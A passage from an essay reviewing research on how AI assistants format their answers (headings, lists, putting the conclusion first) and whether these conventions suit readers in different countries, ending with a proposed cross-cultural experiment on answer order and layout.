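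*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) mainly tested tone. In the experiment, 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics such as food. One version of the chatbot had a human name, informal language, emojis, and replies of varying speed and length. Another was warm and asked friendly follow-up questions. A third combined these features, and a fourth had none of them. Brazilians generally reported more trust in the humanlike versions and more willingness to use the AI again. In Japan, the informal version without the added warmth lowered both. Each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers call the country results exploratory. The experiment changed emojis and reply length, which are matters of form, together with the name, tone and speed, so it can't show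 which of these put the Japanese participants off.

*From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in the United States, Britain and five continental European countries about their use of chatbots for emotional support and their attitudes toward it. It didn't measure reactions to any response format. The share who had used chatbots this way ranged from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in Britain. British and American users also trusted the chatbots more and saw more benefits in them. Assistants' usual format may suit English speakers better, but so may the quality of the assistants' English, and the survey can't separate the two.

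### What people choose

Votes on real answers are better evidence about form. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous answers. Answers with more bold type, headings and lists won more often, even after the researchers allowed for which model had written each one. Bold type had the strongest link with winning. Between two otherwise evenly matched answers, the one with one standard deviation more bold type would win about 54% of the time. After the researchers also allowed for length and vocabulary, that figure fell to 53%, and lists then had almost no separate link with winning.

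The pattern also varied with the type of request. Responses with bold type won more often for both explanations and advice, but responses with lists did so only for explanations. The researchers sorted requests by keywords and left about a third unclassified, so this only weakly suggests that French users expect different formatting for explanations and advice.

Models from Mistral, a French company, were among the heaviest formatters on the site. When the researchers removed the contribution of formatting from the ranking, Mistral Large fell from 3rd place to 24th, while OpenAI's GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Heavy formatting is therefore not limited to American companies, although Mistral may have learned it from other companies' models or from public rankings.

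Like the Chatbot Arena votes, these show only a correlation. They are also a poor guide to what helps people. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale fact-checked 50 conversations from another collection, and in two of them the user had picked the answer with the most mistakes.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger collection, allows a rough comparison between languages. It contains judgments from more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. One company's annotators judged answers in English, and another's judged answers in 13 other languages, with Chinese making up 30% of the tasks. Both groups tended to choose the more formatted answer. Length mattered less to the multilingual group, whose preferred answers were 3.6% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 9% to 19% in the English sets. Their preferred answers had only 7% more list items than the rejected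 ones but more than three times as many headings, although headings were rare in both.

The researchers built one reward model from the English judgments and another from the multilingual ones, and used each to train a copy of Llama 3.3. The table shows the average answer to one set of English test questions.

| Model | Characters | Headings | Bold phrases | List items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 1,828 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
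| Trained on English judgments | 6,920 | 6.6 | 15.4 | 16.5 |
| Trained on multilingual judgments | 1,830 | 1.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

One request was for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music with letters. The model trained on English judgments added a guide to the notation, a list of software and tips for composers. The one trained on multilingual judgments gave the tune and a short explanation.

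This comes close to an experiment that changes only the judges, but the two groups of annotators also worked for different companies and judged different kinds of requests, and the first model trained for 430 steps and the second for 90. Training time doesn't explain the whole difference, because a third model, trained for 100 steps with an older reward model, averaged 1.6 headings and 8.3 bold phrases. The companies' instructions to their annotators could still explain much of it.

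The main gap in this research is the lack of an experiment that changes only the layout or order of an AI answer and tests it on readers in several countries. Researchers could adapt the design of *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025), in which native Japanese speakers read three translations of the same five emails. The translations came from prompts with different amounts of guidance on Japanese communication norms. Participants rated how appropriate each version was and whether they would do what it asked. A test of order would keep the content and tone the same and change only where the conclusion appears.

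### The case that the format simply works

Assistants may use headings, lists and early conclusions because these help people read, whoever invented them. Decimal numerals came from India, and people elsewhere use them because they make arithmetic easier. If an answer-first format is similarly useful, its origin in offices matters little, and the votes of French and multilingual judges are unsurprising.

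Research on reading supports much of this argument. In 1997 the web researchers John Morkes and Jakob Nielsen tested several versions of a website about Nebraska. A version laid out for scanning, with bulleted lists, scored 47% higher than one in promotional prose on a combined measure that included speed, errors, memory and satisfaction. A version with about half the words scored 58% higher.

Headings matter even more to blind people who listen to a page through a screen reader, because they can jump from one heading to the next instead of hearing everything. In a survey published in 2024 by WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, about seven in ten screen-reader users said they usually start looking for information on a long page this way. This works only if the software marks the heading as a heading, because a screen reader can't jump to a line that only looks like a heading because it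 is in bold type.

People on phones have a similar reason to want the answer early, since a long introduction can push it off the first screen. In Amat-Lefort and colleagues' survey, 88.2% of the people who use chatbots for emotional support usually use a smartphone. But wide tables are harder to read on a phone, so the format doesn't help phone users in every way.

Stating the main point early and explicitly also helps some people who find reading hard. *Comprehension Breakdown with Inductively Organized Text* tested average fourth-grade readers and sixth-graders with reading disabilities, and nearly all had trouble with paragraphs that put the main idea late. Second-language readers can benefit from explicit prose too. In *Reverse Cohesion Effect in Second-Language Reading Comprehension*, Ogiso (2020) had 20 Japanese undergraduates read English texts, and those with weaker English recalled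 more when the text spelled out how its parts were connected. An assistant that hinted at its point to follow Japanese tradition could therefore confuse a Japanese user reading in English.

Layout may also save effort without improving comprehension. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) showed 18 graduate students the reasoning of several AI models as a debate transcript, as 12 separate attempts with a count of votes, or as a diagram. The students understood all three about equally well, scoring 79% to 82%, but rated the diagram 0.9 points lower in effort than the 12 attempts on a five-point scale. The diagram showed only the main lines of argument, so part of the saving may come from having less to read.

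Together, these findings are a good reason not to drop the standard format for the sake of cultural respect. The people most likely to be worse off without it include those who listen to text read aloud, read in a second language or find reading difficult.

### Useful for whom, and for what

Most of this evidence concerns finding information or identifying the main point. People also read to learn a method, judge an argument or find comfort, and their purpose affects what they take from a text. Horiba's *Task-induced strategic processing in L2 text comprehension* describes two experiments that show this. In one, people who read texts as news formed a clearer picture of the situation described, while those who read them as literature remembered more of the wording. In the other, people who read for study made more inferences and recalled more ideas than those who read for entertainment. A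 bulleted summary might therefore suit people reading for news but remove the wording that literary readers want.

The evidence for putting the conclusion first is weaker than the evidence for headings. In a 1972 experiment, John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read people a vague passage about washing clothes. Those who learned the topic beforehand recalled about twice as many ideas as those who learned it afterwards or not at all. But someone who asks an assistant a question already knows the topic, and the experiment didn't test the effect of learning the conclusion first.

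The closest thing to a cross-country test of order is Spyridakis and Fukuoka's *The effect of inductively versus deductively organized text on American and Japanese readers* (2002), which used ordinary explanatory texts. Americans did equally well with an early or a late thesis, while Japanese readers recalled more with a late one. For recall alone, a late thesis would be the better default because it helped Japanese readers without hurting Americans, but it would make people who want only the verdict wait for it. The advantage of a late main point may also depend on the text. When 329 Japanese college students read a passage with either the problem or the solution first, the order made no significant difference to their total recall.

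Familiarity could explain why readers in the two countries differed. An earlier paper, *The organization of Japanese expository passages* by Fukuoka and Spyridakis (1999), argues that the structure readers are used to determines whether an order borrowed from another country works. If so, Japanese readers who learned to open essays with a thesis may no longer do better with a late one. A format can also become easier to read as it spreads, so a test on people who have used chatbots for years might find that the chatbot format works best partly because they are used to it.

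Explicit prose also has limits. In experiments published in 1996, Danielle McNamara and colleagues found that pupils who already knew something about a subject did better on some questions requiring deeper understanding when the text left them to work out the connections. This is an argument for what Hinds called reader-responsible prose, but it applies because of what readers know, not their nationality. A reply that leaves out some explanation may suit a Norwegian cardiologist asking about a heart drug better than a Japanese teenager asking the same question.

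### Differences within and between countries

If people in one country mostly wanted the same thing, a developer could set the format by country. Amat-Lefort and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in users' attitudes to emotional support lay between countries after allowing for characteristics such as age and education. This share is

variance between countries ÷ (variance between countries + variance among people in the same country).

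Country accounted for 4.2% of the variation in perceived benefits, 5.0% in use and 6.1% in trust. The researchers conclude that demographics drive most of the variation, but the low shares for country don't establish that, because people of the same age, income and religion also differ from one another. All seven countries are wealthy and Western, so country's share might be larger in a survey that included Japan or Nigeria.

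Differences between countries can matter noticeably when choosing a default, even if they account for only 5% of the variance in a preference. Suppose two countries are the same size. In one, 61% of people want the verdict first and the rest want it last. In the other, only 39% want it first. Overall, people split evenly, so the variance of this yes-or-no preference is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each country is 0.11 away from the overall average, so the variance between them is 0.11 × 0.11, or about 0.012, which is about 5% of the total.

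A single default would suit half of these people. Separate defaults for the two countries would suit 61%, but the other 39% would still get the wrong order. They might also find it harder to object, since the developer could say the format was made for people like them. The survey measured attitudes to chatbots, not to the order of an answer, so the true share for preferences about form could be higher or lower than 5%.

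The other surveys give similar reasons for caution. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of values, preferences varied so widely within each country that a default for the average Indian or the average American would be wrong for many people in both countries. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found few regional differences in what people asked for, though one was large. Respondents from Germanic Europe were 21 percentage points more likely to ask for prudence, the category that includes clarifying questions. By comparison, men were about 13 points less likely than others to ask for friendliness. The analysis was exploratory, so whether German users want more questions before an answer still needs testing.

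Defaults set by language would group people differently, with one for English covering Lagos, Delhi and Chicago, and one for Spanish covering Madrid and Mexico City. Models' answers already vary by language, though no one chose a default. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models leaned less towards reason and autonomy in French, Italian and Portuguese than in English, and some moved towards tradition and security in Hindi. An Indian who speaks Hindi and English may therefore get more traditional advice in Hindi, whatever their own values.

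Setting a default by language makes the most sense where the grammar requires a choice, as Japanese grammar does between polite and plain verb endings. It makes less sense for the placement of the verdict, which can come first or last in any of these languages.

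## What respecting several conventions of form would require

If a user's language doesn't settle where the verdict should go, a developer who wants to respect more than one convention needs another way to decide. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, who try to design AI systems for people with different values or preferences, face a similar problem with opinions. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of pluralistic model, and each suggests a different way to handle form.

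### Three kinds of pluralism

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. When a user asks about the lamps on the river path, such a model might give the arguments for switching them off at midnight, for leaving them on, and for counting the bats for another year before deciding.

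An answer can report several opinions, but it can't follow several conventions of form as easily because its parts can come in only one order. If a reply gives its conclusion first and then repeats itself with the conclusion last, a reader who wanted to follow the reasoning first has already seen the conclusion. An assistant could put a second version behind a button, but the developer would pay for the extra text and the reader would have one more choice to make.

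Covering a range of views also changes the form of an answer. Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that the methods that turn a text predictor into an assistant make its answers longer, with each one combining content from several of the original model's answers. A longer, combined answer may help someone who is still deliberating, but not someone who wants to know whether to replace a washing machine today.

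A steerably pluralistic model can faithfully reflect a chosen perspective, such as a school of philosophy or the views of a group. For form, this means writing in whatever order, layout and tone someone has chosen. This kind of pluralism applies best to form because each reply needs only one, but someone still has to choose the form and describe it precisely. It is much easier to check whether an assistant has followed the instruction "put the conclusion last" than "write the way Japanese people do". Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad attributes can hide differences among the people they are supposed to represent.

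A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would, which is useful for simulating a survey. In the earlier example, 70% of people prefer lists for 70% of their requests and the other 30% prefer prose for 70% of theirs, so a list default satisfies 58% of requests. An assistant that instead chose lists at random for 58% of its answers would give people the form they wanted in only

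0.58 × 0.58 + 0.42 × 0.42 ≈ 51%

of cases. Matching the population makes more sense as a way to vary the answers that judges see when developers collect preferences.

Researchers have worked much more on steering and matching a distribution than on showing the range. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, found 29 papers that specified both a kind of pluralism and the people whose preferences counted. They classified 16 under steering, 18 under matching a distribution and only four under showing the range, with some papers counted more than once.

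### Settings, memory and edits

OpenAI added a "Headers and lists" setting to ChatGPT in December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* shows job interview tips with the setting turned up and turned down. One version is a checklist and the other a paragraph, but both give the same five steps in the same order. The other characteristics on the page are warmth, enthusiasm and emojis, so a user who wants the reasons before the conclusion has to ask for that in the custom instructions.

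Memory could save people from describing their preferences, but remembering facts about someone doesn't ensure a suitable reply. *LikeBench* (Rahman, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in conversations with 50 simulated users over ten sessions. Qwen3 recalled facts about the users more accurately than DeepSeek R1 (93% against 86%), but its replies scored lower for how well they suited the user (2.9 against 3.7 out of 5). It was also worse at matching their preferred length and formality. GPT-5 scored highest overall, although it often wrote too much for users who wanted short replies.

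All five models scored lower in the sixth session than in the third. Keeping a short summary of each user's preferences, updated after every turn, slightly improved the two best models' scores but not the other three's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the five, also played the users and scored the replies. Newer assistants may do better than these models did.

Two earlier tests found similar weaknesses. In *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025), models were fairly good at recalling facts about a user but weakest at applying preferences to new requests. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), prompts designed to make models follow stated preferences also led them to invent preferences.

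An assistant can also learn from what people change in its drafts. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes a method that uses a person's edits across several tasks to adapt later drafts so they need less editing. Such edits could reveal a preference the user has no name for, such as putting a request after its justification. But the Japanese and American employees who wrote emails to an imaginary supervisor kept about nine-tenths of the assistant's drafts even when the style didn't match their own, so an unedited draft is weak evidence that its form suited the writer.

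### Following the user's own writing

A person's first message contains some evidence about the kind of answer they want. Someone who explains a situation for three paragraphs before asking a question might like an answer that builds up to its point the same way, though they might equally want a single sentence.

ChatGPT already follows users' wording closely. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) analysed real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight languages. It measured how much more likely than usual each side was to use a word, or type of word, right after the other had used it. For common nouns in English, the increase averaged 44 percentage points for ChatGPT and 14 for its users. ChatGPT also echoed small words such as pronouns and prepositions about twice as strongly as users did. The study didn't examine layout or order.

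Copying too much of a user's style can produce stereotypes. *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports how GPT-3.5 replied to messages in ten varieties of English. The replies kept 78% of the distinctive features of American English, 16% of those of Indian English and 2% of those of Jamaican English. When told to imitate the user's style, models gave replies that native speakers found especially prone to stereotyping, and GPT-4 was worse in this respect than GPT-3.5. A user in Mumbai who explains the background before making a request may welcome a reply in the same order but not want it to imitate Indian English.

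Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, tested whether a system can infer people's style preferences from how they write. Each simulated user had a trait, such as writing enthusiastically, and a random rule linked that trait to a preference, such as for persuasive answers. The rule changed between runs, so stereotypes about what enthusiastic people like could not help. The most reliable method was to train a small program to predict a user's strongest preference from earlier messages, then add a style instruction to the prompt.

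With Qwen-3.5-27B, the adapted answer beat the standard one for 64% of users, excluding ties. This rose to 69% when the program had four earlier messages instead of two, and to 74% when the researchers supplied the true preference. But accuracy fell from 81% to about 71% on a test of common misconceptions, and from 93% to 79% on a test of age bias. Spohn and colleagues describe the side effects as generally small, but these two losses would matter to a developer.

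### Asking first

Asking is the most direct way to find out what someone wants. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

expected result of the best reply after hearing the answer − expected result of the best reply now.

In the example population, an assistant that knows nothing about people's preferences does best by replying with a list, which satisfies 58% of them. If it asks whether someone usually prefers lists, it can satisfy 70%, a gain of 12 percentage points. If it asks whether they want a list this time, it can satisfy everyone, a gain of 42 points over 58%. These figures assume that people know what they want and don't mind being asked, but someone who only wants the date of a battle probably would mind.

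Models can learn to ask better questions. Pranav M R and colleagues trained one on simulated users who left details out of their image requests. In a test with 76 people, the trained model helped them match a reference picture more closely than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. But people may find it harder to say how an argument should unfold than what colour a car should be.

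Without such training, models tend to ask too few questions. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) gave 21 models up to five turns to discover a simulated user's preferences, and the models asked an average of 1.42 questions. In 29% of cases, the personalised answer suited the user less well than a generic one. Li and colleagues also point out that the same person may want technical terms when studying for a medical exam and plain words in a medical emergency. A saved preference can therefore be wrong for the request at hand.

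Answering questions first can also make people review an assistant's replies less carefully. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. Two of the three replies each person received broke a stated requirement. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied with the assistant, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each reply and accepted 52% of the faulty ones unchanged, compared with 81 seconds and 39% for the others.

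People were most likely to miss a fault in a part of the reply they had been asked about, accepting 60% of these replies compared with 43% when the fault was elsewhere. The replies also followed the preferences people had just stated, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting a more suitable answer. If suitability is part of the cause, readers might also scrutinize an answer too little when it is in their favourite form.

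### Training on more than one convention

The methods so far adapt an existing model, but developers could also change what it learns. Zhang and colleagues, who surveyed people's values in five countries, tested whether training could move a model towards a chosen value, such as tradition. Models trained on answers that a model had written to represent diverse values won about 70% to 90% of comparisons, while those trained on answers sampled in the usual way did little better than the originals. Giving a model ten examples in the prompt also worked better when the examples came from the more varied set. A developer could apply this to form by asking for four answers with the same content in different orders.

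Local professionals could write the examples. Examples may guide a model better than a description of a genre's parts, but models given the Bangladeshi psychologists' examples still didn't perform as well as the psychologists.

A developer could also train a separate reward model for each group. In the example population, the list group's reward model would learn odds of 0.7 to 0.3 in favour of lists, and the prose group's would learn the reverse. If the penalty β is 0.1 and the model starts out using both forms equally, training raises those odds to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to 1. Each group would almost always get its usual form, which would satisfy 70% of requests in both. But the other form, which people want for the remaining 30%, would nearly disappear from the answers, just as the minority's preferred form did when everyone shared a reward model. To prevent this, the reward models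 would also have to distinguish between types of request.

Maintaining a model for every community is expensive. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a cheaper method, Group Preference Optimization, which adapts one model to a group using a few examples. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, in which a general model works with several community-specific models and a further model summarises their contributions. The summary may preserve several opinions, but it would put them all into a single form.

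Building models locally doesn't guarantee that they follow local conventions. Mistral's models format heavily, and Qwen's vocabulary differs from that of native Chinese writing. But a local company can at least choose its own judges and examples instead of waiting for a foreign developer to change theirs.

### What a guess gains and costs

Suppose an assistant guesses which group each user belongs to and is right with probability *a*. A correct guess gives users the form they want 70% of the time, and a wrong guess 30% of the time. The share of satisfied requests is therefore

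0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) = 0.3 + 0.4*a*.

This is higher than the 58% for a single list default only if *a* is above 0.7. But even poor guesses help the prose group, because the single default satisfies only 30% of its requests. At *a* = 0.7, the share of requests satisfied rises from 30% to 58% for the prose group and falls from 70% to 58% for the list group.

| Policy | List group | Prose group | Everyone |
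|---|---|---|---|
| Lists for everyone | 70% | 30% | 58% |
| Guess, right half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Guess, right 70% of the time | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Guess, right 85% of the time | 64% | 64% | 64% |
| Guess, always right | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Lists unless there are strong signs of the prose group | 68% | 50% | 63% |

If guesses about which group a user belongs to are 70% accurate, a developer who cares only about the total number of mismatches has no reason to guess, but one who wants to treat the groups equally has a strong reason to. The total also counts every mismatch equally. If people resent a wrong guess about who they are more than they resent a standard format, the guesses need to be more accurate.

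An overall accuracy figure can be misleading. A program that assumes everyone belongs to the list group is right for 70% of people but wrong for everyone else, which is the same result as using a single default. The developer therefore needs to know the accuracy for each group.

The last row of the table shows a more cautious policy, in which the assistant uses lists unless it has strong evidence that someone prefers prose. It recognises half of the prose group and mistakenly switches 5% of the list group to prose. Out of every 100 people, it correctly switches 15 and wrongly switches between three and four. The prose group gains 20 points, the list group loses two, and the total rises. Whether real systems can do this well is unknown. Spohn and colleagues measured how often an adapted answer beat a standard one, not how often a guess about someone's preference was right, so their 64% can't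 be compared with the 70% threshold.

### The case for a common standard

Some people would object to the guessing itself. Scholars accused contrastive rhetoric of stereotyping, and OpenAI told its models not to infer a taste in food from traditional clothing. Models can stereotype too. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that telling a model that someone speaks a German dialect increased its bias more than showing it text in the dialect did. Persona instructions also didn't reproduce the advice that models gave in other languages.

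These are good reasons not to put a user's supposed nationality into a prompt. They are weaker reasons not to use the person's own messages, edits and stated wishes. But writing style can also reveal someone's background, and the losses on the age-bias test show that a system can become less fair without using any group label. Wu and Bodhwani suggest that labels such as country or age are best used to define and audit a group, not to assume what its members think. For example, a developer could ask a sample of users where they live to check whether the assistant serves them equally well, but keep that information out of the assistant's prompts.

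A common form also makes answers predictable. Readers learn where to find the conclusion and the warnings, and a developer can test one format more thoroughly than twenty. Staff in many hospitals hand over patients in a fixed order called SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) so that a tired colleague will notice if a part is missing. This is a strong argument for a standard wherever many people have to check the same kind of text quickly. It doesn't show that the conclusion should come first, since SBAR puts the recommendation last. It also has little force for condolence letters, which people don't read to check for missing parts.

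Another argument is that people may want to learn the dominant form because it gives them opportunities. In "The Silenced Dialogue" (1988), the American educator Lisa Delpit argued that schools and workplaces have codes of power, including ways of speaking and writing, and that people who didn't grow up with these codes benefit from explicit teaching. She criticized, among others, well-meaning teachers who avoided direct instruction so as not to impose on Black and poor children, while many of the parents wanted their children to learn the codes. The Finnish scientists who learned to write European grant proposals had a similar interest.

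Delpit's argument is a good reason for an assistant to master the dominant forms and offer them, but not to apply them silently, because she also wanted pupils to learn that the codes are arbitrary and reflect who holds power. If an assistant moves a request to the first sentence without comment, the user gets a conventional email but may not learn the convention. The assistant could add a short note, such as "I put the request first because many British firms expect it. I can put your reasons first if you prefer."

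Her argument also applies mainly to texts that other people will judge, such as a letter the assistant drafts for the user to send, and less to explanations meant only for the user. The recipient's expectations matter for a letter, and the user may know them better than the assistant does.

Someone must still decide which conventions an assistant supports. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that developers would have to decide which attributes a model may adopt, and that the choice could be arbitrary. A list of approved national styles would repeat Kaplan's mistake, and no list could include every profession, region and generation. Smaller groups are also harder to study, because fewer people are available to say what they want. But a single default also involves a decision, which a few companies have already made for everyone. These companies could at least publish the forms an assistant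 supports, say who helped define each one, and let communities propose others.

### A test a developer could run

A developer could run the missing experiment on order and layout, with judges from several communities, at moderate cost.

A study would need judges from the same professions in each place, because comparing nurses in Lagos with programmers in Chicago wouldn't show whether a difference came from profession or place. It could recruit 100 nurses and 100 programmers in each of Osaka, Lagos and Chicago. The tasks would be roughly 40 ordinary requests, including practical advice, explanations, complaints and condolence letters. The judges would imagine receiving the letters.

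For each task, the developer would first list every claim, condition and warning that the answer must contain. Local writers would then use that list to write four versions, one for each combination of verdict first or last and bullets or paragraphs. They would write directly in the judges' language, since a translation might remove cues that connect the parts of a text, and keep the versions about the same length. Other readers would check which claims each version contains. If two versions differed in their claims, as the two river-path passages did, the developer would drop the pair or test it separately as a change of both form and content.

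Judges would see two versions at a time, in random order and without knowing who or what wrote them. The versions in each pair would differ in layout or in the order of their content, but not both. Judges would say which version they would rather receive and whether either seemed rude, then answer a question testing their understanding of a text. Some versions would contain a deliberate mistake, to test whether people are less likely to notice it when the form is familiar.

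The judges should be people, because Spohn and colleagues found that an AI judge gave higher marks for personalisation to a model they had merely told to act as if it knew the user well. If each of the 600 judges made 20 comparisons at two minutes each, the work would take 400 hours. Zhang and colleagues' annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At those rates, the judging would cost between about $11,000 and $36,000, not counting the writers' pay.

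The developer would report results separately for each group and type of task, because an average can hide serious errors. A hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani also applies to form. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of another group of the same size want the verdict first. An assistant that swapped the two groups' percentages would still match the overall 50–50 split. The developer would also report how much people within each group disagree. With 100 judges, each counted once, a 60% preference has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between groups could be due to chance.

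The best policy would depend on the results. If every group preferred answers that put the verdict first, and understood them at least as well as answers in another order, the developer could keep the current default with more confidence. If nurses differed from programmers in all three cities, the default should depend more on the kind of work than on the country. If each group were evenly split, setting a default for each group would not help much, and the assistant would need to ask users what they prefer or offer a setting.

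In a second round, the same judges could use four versions of the assistant for their own requests: one with a fixed format, one with a setting for order, one that guesses from their messages, and one that asks one question first. For each group, the developer would record how satisfied people were, how long they took, and how many planted mistakes they caught.
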